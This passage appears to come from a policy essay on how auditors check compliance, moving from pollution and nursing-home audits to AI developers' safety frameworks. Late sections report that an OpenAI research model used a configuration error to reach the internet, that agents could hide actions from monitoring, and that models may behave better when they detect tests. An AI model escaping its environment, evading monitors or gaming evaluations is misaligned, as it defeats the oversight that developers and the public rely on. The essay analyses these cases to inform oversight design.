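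Plants in the Gujarat system chose and paid their auditors. Auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

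The researchers randomly divided 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups of nearly equal size. The control plants continued to hire their own auditors. The other plants got a different system, which combined four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
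- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, while the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

The repeat visits also covered some control plants near the end of the experiment, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The results were clearest for suspended particles from boiler chimneys. The table shows the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

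| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors at the control plants put only 7 per cent of readings above the limit, while the re-checks put 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests fraud because the re-checks did not show the same cluster. They would have shown it if the plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that suited the plants. Auditors probably chose figures just below the limit because a very clean result would have looked suspicious or needed proper measurements to support it.

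Across all pollutants, auditors at the control plants falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants to which they were randomly assigned. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not simply from choosing more honest auditors.

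About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where it was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from honest audits, and they made nearly all the reductions. A regulator that judged the reform only by how many plants passed would have wrongly concluded that the reform had achieved little.

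The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since the pollution auditors reported rose sharply when it began. The changes also seem to depend on each other. A higher fee would not help if auditors could collect it and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a few re-checks might not deter auditors from being lenient to win business.

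These results cast doubt on the independence rules in the EU and Illinois, which still let a client replace an auditor who reports too much, as X did. The EU's ten-year limit on how long an auditor can serve one platform is also unlikely to solve the problem, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not. In the police agreements, a court appoints the monitor, so the city cannot choose a lenient one, but the monitor still earns more if supervision continues.

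Random assignment is harder when an auditor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. They also caution that their study lasted only two years and that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with auditors. The regulator was also unusually cooperative. It approved the changes in advance and took part in the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations.

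Re-checks were relatively simple in Gujarat because two people using the same instrument should get similar readings. Deciding whether a body complies "substantially" takes more judgement. If honest auditors often disagree, a re-check cannot easily expose a dishonest one.

### Vague standards and consistent inspectors

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing homes in Australia and the United States and found that inspectors agreed less often when their instructions were more detailed. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, such as respect for residents' dignity and a homelike environment. In most US states at the time, inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state rules. The researchers had initially assumed that the Australian standards were too vague for inspectors to apply consistently.

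They tested this in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team, and neither could discuss the standards with the other during the visit. Both then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability of the homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes.

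American studies had produced much lower figures. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams cited 437 deficiencies between them but agreed on only 8 per cent. In Tennessee, a second team cited only 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited a day earlier. The highest agreement, 58 per cent of deficiencies, came from a study of 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where the two teams visited together.

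These percentages exaggerate the difference, because they measure different things. Suppose two inspectors check 500 rules. Each cites 20 violations, and five are the same. They agree on only five of the 35 rules that either cited, or 14 per cent. But they also agree that the home met 465 other rules, so they agree on 94 per cent of all 500. The American studies used measures like the first, and the Australian study counted agreement that a home had met a standard.

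Still, easy passes do not fully explain the Australian result. Homes met 12 of the 31 standards less than half the time, and the inspectors agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The gap between the countries is probably real, though nobody can tell its size from these studies.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, which helped them explain the gap. American inspectors had too many rules to remember. One told them that inspectors used 10 per cent of the rules repeatedly and never cited most of the others. Detailed rules had given inspectors more discretion, because they often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. One problem could lead to one citation, three or none.

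In one home, the kitchen's problems looked so serious that the team did not have time to check them properly. It marked every dietary rule as met and waited for a specialist. Two weeks later, a dietitian marked many of those rules as not met. Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. They had to list the good and bad evidence on each and explain their ratings to the home's managers.

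Detailed rules also made inspections of American homes easier to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. One manager said, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Australian inspectors asked residents whether they enjoyed the activities, and managers had less control over the answers. This is good evidence that broad standards can reduce creative compliance.

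The study is less helpful on self-serving interpretation, because it mainly tested whether inspectors agreed with each other. The researchers did ask 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes, and the directors' ratings matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. The directors were only slightly generous to themselves. However, they gave these ratings soon after an inspection, so some may have known what the inspectors thought.

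The Australian system also had advantages that the AI laws and the EU's platform audits lack. Government inspectors applied the standards, and the homes neither chose nor paid them. The industry, unions and consumer groups had helped negotiate the standards, and 93 per cent of directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. Nursing home owners seldom challenged the standards in court. These advantages would not protect a vague standard if the regulated company decided what it meant and the auditor wanted to be hired again.

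Inspectors can be consistent and still be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare this to a 13-inch ruler marked as 12 inches, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. Two inspectors who trained in the same office may share a leniency. The researchers suspected serious differences between Australian states, and their main study used only one nurse, rather than a second team, to check each official team.

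The Australian method of recording judgements may be easier to copy than the trust behind it. When a team must write down the evidence for and against compliance with each standard, a manager, reviewer or court has something specific to challenge. Illinois requires AI auditors to explain material deviations, but not to record the evidence for each commitment they think a developer has kept. Requiring that record would make an overly generous opinion easier to detect, although a developer could still choose a lenient auditor.

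## Applying the test to an AI developer's safety framework

An AI developer writes its own safety framework, and an auditor then judges whether the developer has complied with it. The auditor can check some of the framework's promises against a calendar or a list of names. Others depend on words such as "adequate" and "strong", which the developer may interpret for itself.

### Three clauses from Anthropic's policy

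Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of the company's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. An auditor can check the interval between two reports by comparing their publication dates. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which an auditor can check from a list of recipients.

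Another clause requires Anthropic to publish a new analysis within 30 days if a model in internal use poses risks that "significantly exceed" those the company has already analysed in public. This deadline is less firm than it looks, because the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model fits this description. If staff suspected this in March and the company made its determination in June, it could publish in early July and be on time.

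The policy also sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double speed would bring two such gains, or 81-fold. However, the normal rate means the rate without much help from AI, which nobody can observe once researchers use AI every day.

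Experts can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's non-public data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day before that announcement and concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model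 and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. It is unclear whether the review is required if the company has met the threshold but no single model has.

Judgements of adequacy are harder still to audit. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer is also in charge of the policy and decides how to interpret it. An auditor can confirm that both approved the assessment, but this clause gives no basis for checking whether they were right to approve it. Anthropic accepts this limit in the outside compliance review it promises to commission roughly once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive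 outcomes".

A state's auditor might not check the policy, because Anthropic calls it voluntary and deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Illinois's auditor would check the framework that Anthropic publishes under the Illinois Act, and that framework could commit Anthropic to less than the policy does.

### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated it as the company's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

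The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. OpenAI had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

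Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, so readers of the framework could not have relied on it beforehand. To accept a developer's reading of an unclear clause, an auditor could require dated records showing that staff applied that reading before deciding to release the model. Contract law is often stricter and interprets an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. But some leniency may be justified here, because OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, and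 a company that expects a penalty for caution may choose a lower rating next time.

The same critics raised a similar question in July, after OpenAI's AI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin thought that the internal model behind the incident met the definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue, so whether OpenAI may keep training a model depends on the framework's wording, which OpenAI is the first to interpret.

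### Changing the standard after falling short

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had not met the full letter of its policy in the first year:

- it finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy;
- it ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts;
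- it did not design the tests in one field to show a sixfold safety margin, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk. The late evaluation would pass almost any test of substantial compliance. The missing testing techniques are potentially more serious, because a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic was judging its own tests when it thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

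Anthropic began to track gaps in its testing techniques, which is a correction in the ordinary sense, but it remedied the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. A warehouse owner who tested the fire alarm three days late could not expect permission to test half as often. Anthropic had a better reason than most, since it found that the shorter interval led staff to rush the tests, and that the three extra days had improved them. But an auditor who looked only at the next year's conduct would see full compliance and might not notice that the standard had changed.

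The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version dropped that general promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

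Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. An auditor would find it very hard to test that condition because it depends on competitors' unreleased work.

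Many of the remaining safety plans are now goals. One, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method was to match or beat everything that outsiders had found through Anthropic's reward programme for such discoveries by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The target is good in some respects, because it has a deadline and a comparison with outsiders' work. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and it describes its roadmap goals as public aims, "not hard commitments".

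Critics and defenders disagree about how much the earlier promises had bound the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post in defence of the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. In a follow-up, thezvi adds that a policy the company can change at any time depends mainly on trust. The text did allow revision, but a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

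Some revisions strengthened the policy. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In July it began to require public disclosure of redactions, but it also reduced the group entitled to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Six versions of the policy were in force at different times in 2026. An auditor covering that year should list every commitment the company had relaxed since the last audit, which would be easy because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes.

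### A framework with 38 of 40 commitments met

Suppose developer A kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework, or 95 per cent. It released its model on 1 March without two safeguards that the framework required before release. Outside testers had not attacked the filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and someone could still copy the model's parameters without a second person's approval. Developer B has the same framework and kept only 34 commitments, but its six failures were late reports and overdue training records.

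| Test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, with a pass mark of 95 | 95%: pass | 85%: fail |
| Severity, with failure for any potential for serious harm | Fail | Pass |
| A list of commitments that nobody may defer | Fail | Pass, if none of the six is on the list |

The percentage test gives the wrong answer for both companies. It also lets a developer improve its score by making more commitments. If developer A had missed three safeguards, it would have scored 92.5 per cent. By adding 20 easy commitments and keeping them all, it could have raised its score to 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent again.

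Developer A would fail a severity test like the one for nursing homes, because the absence of either safeguard could contribute to many deaths. But the company might reply that its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, so attacking the filter would have been a formality. To reject that argument, the auditor would need evidence of what the model can do, and the developer may have collected too little of it.

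The list avoids this argument, because the framework required two safeguards before release and the company released the model without them. However, a developer with a harmless model would fail too, though it could have avoided this by waiting a few weeks for the test. It also matters who writes the list, because a developer would be tempted to leave off anything it expected to finish late. A legislature could prevent this without any technical knowledge by listing every safeguard that a framework makes a condition of release.

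Under Illinois's undefined wording, an auditor could defend either result for developer A, but would have to describe the two failures as material deviations.

### The remediation plan

Suppose the auditor reports on 1 June, three months after the release. A useful remediation plan would name an owner and a date for each correction, and limit what the model can do until the corrections are made.

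| Finding | Correction and deadline | Owner | Limit from 2 June | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company attacked the filter | Outside testers attack it and engineers fix what they find, by 30 June | Head of safeguards | Only vetted researchers can get detailed answers about dangerous pathogens | Different testers, chosen by the auditor, repeat the attack in July and October |
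| One employee alone can copy the model's parameters | The system demands two approvals for every copy, by 31 July | Head of security | Only ten named employees have access | An outside security firm tries to make a copy with a single account |
| Nobody stopped the release | The launch system blocks a release until staff have filed evidence of each safeguard, by 15 June | Chief executive | No new releases | The auditor checks the records for the next launch |

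The interim limits protect the public until the permanent corrections are ready. They should start at once, even though this inconveniences customers who use the model for ordinary biology. The plan should also set out what happens if the developer misses a deadline. If the filter still fails on 30 June, for example, the developer could withdraw the model from general use until the filter passes.

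Without the third finding, which deals with the cause, the developer could repair this model and release the next one in the same way. The developer should also search its records for misuse of the filter and unexplained copies of the parameters since 1 March, because correcting the problem in June would not remedy a theft that took place in April.

None of these limits would work if the developer had published the model's parameters for anyone to download, because it could not recall the copies or add a filter to them. For such a model, someone has to check the listed safeguards before release.

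Anthropic's policy includes part of this process. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action and update its board every quarter. It does not promise to publish a plan, and it says it "may" tell the public about a breach that involves a material safety risk.

### Auditing products that change within weeks

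A yearly audit is slow for this industry. A developer that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine in a year, so the auditor may report on a failure after several newer models have replaced the one concerned. The problem arises even with a shorter delay: METR's review assessed the models of mid-July and appeared on 5 November, four days before the date on Mythos 5.2's safety document.

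Homewood and colleagues let the company decide when to review compliance, who conducts the review, and how a finding of non-compliance should affect further development and deployment. A company could sensibly combine a full annual audit with a quick check of the listed safeguards before every major release. A quick check could have caught both of developer A's failures before 1 March.

Severity is also harder to judge than in a nursing home, where an inspector may see an injury. An AI auditor has to estimate harm that has not happened, from tests that may not measure the right thing. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise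 tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could lead to a clean finding for its developer. Nursing homes can also behave better during inspections, but their inspectors can arrive unannounced.

Redactions limit what readers can do with the results. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing text. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that heavy redaction made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable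 ground for secrecy, but readers must then trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

A second reviewer with full access would reduce that dependence, if enough qualified reviewers existed. Anthropic notes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews. It wants reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead and whose income does not depend entirely on AI companies, but few groups meet both conditions.

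*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests where more auditors might come from. It argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, a wider task than checking a framework clause by clause. The auditing institute AVERI led the work, with contributors from more than two dozen organisations. These include research groups that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Early audit teams may need to combine safety researchers with experienced certifiers.

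### The 2026 pauses as voluntary remediation

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's own systems that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring before resuming training.

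This resembles a remediation plan. OpenAI limited the dangerous activity at once, looked for weaknesses beyond the one that caused the incident, and tested its defences by attacking them. But it decided for itself what would count as safe enough, ran the tests and judged the results. The public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review of some of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. It also reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have fixed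 everything, but a nursing home inspector who accepted the same assurance without checking would be repeating the error that federal reviewers criticised.

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had raised its own safety and security standards, not in response to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. The number of issues fixed reflects effort but, like the closure rate at Texas City, doesn't measure how serious the problems were.

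Anthropic set both the standard and the date. It has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators could check whether the company meets its new standard before training starts in January, though no law gives them the power to stop the training.

Both pauses had real downsides for the developers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So the pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes correct a problem without a legal order. They are weaker evidence that a company would do so when it was behind its competitors, or would wait until an outsider was satisfied. An outside check would have lengthened OpenAI's 11-day pause, but a reviewer already working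 inside the company might have added only a few days.

### The case against legal thresholds

The main objection is that firms will respond by writing weaker frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it when needed, and not break it or lie about it. If no condition of release could be deferred, as in the worked example, companies would be more tempted to promise less, because they could avoid the rule by no longer describing their safeguards as conditions of release.

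The evidence that the law causes developers to weaken their frameworks is mixed. Anthropic concluded from its lapses in 2024 that its policy needed more flexibility, when no state penalised it for breaking the policy. It gave competition as the reason for rewriting the policy in 2026. Frameworks can evidently weaken without legal pressure, but Anthropic's separate compliance documents suggest how a company might keep its legal promises narrower than its public ones.

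Besides tolerating small failures, legislatures can limit the damage by setting minimum contents for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would, and by requiring a waiting period of, say, 60 days before any weaker version takes effect. The waiting period would stop a company from relaxing a safeguard the week before a release that would breach it. It would need an exception for changes that fix an error. It also could not make a company promise enough in the first place, a problem that only a review of the framework's adequacy addresses.

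Penalties may also discourage companies from disclosing lapses. Anthropic published its four lapses voluntarily, but a company that faced up to $1 million for each might not have disclosed them. To reduce this risk, a regulator could waive the penalty for a minor lapse that the company disclosed and corrected before the audit, and increase the penalty for one that it hid.

A law can regulate how a company applies its safety thresholds even if, as some people argue, the science is too immature to fix the thresholds themselves. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it has been "difficult to operationalize". A statute that had copied the February wording would now contain a definition that the company considers wrong, which is a good reason to keep such definitions out of statutes. A law can still require the company to name who decides, record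 the evidence and obtain a second opinion by a fixed date, whatever the current definition is. CSIS notes that a preference for flexible frameworks does not necessarily mean that companies want to do less about safety. Companies that don't want to do less should have little objection to recording how they used the flexibility.

The remaining objection is Anthropic's own argument about competition. A rule that makes careful developers stop and repair their safeguards may give the lead to careless ones. Among companies under the same law, this is a reason to have a binding rule, because it holds all of them back equally. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern every relevant developer, and Amodei wants regulators to be able to block releases and training runs that carry unacceptable risk. The objection is stronger for competitors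 abroad that never offer their models in the United States. Amodei says American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a repair lasting a few weeks would use up a small part of that lead, while a year-long repair could use up all of it.
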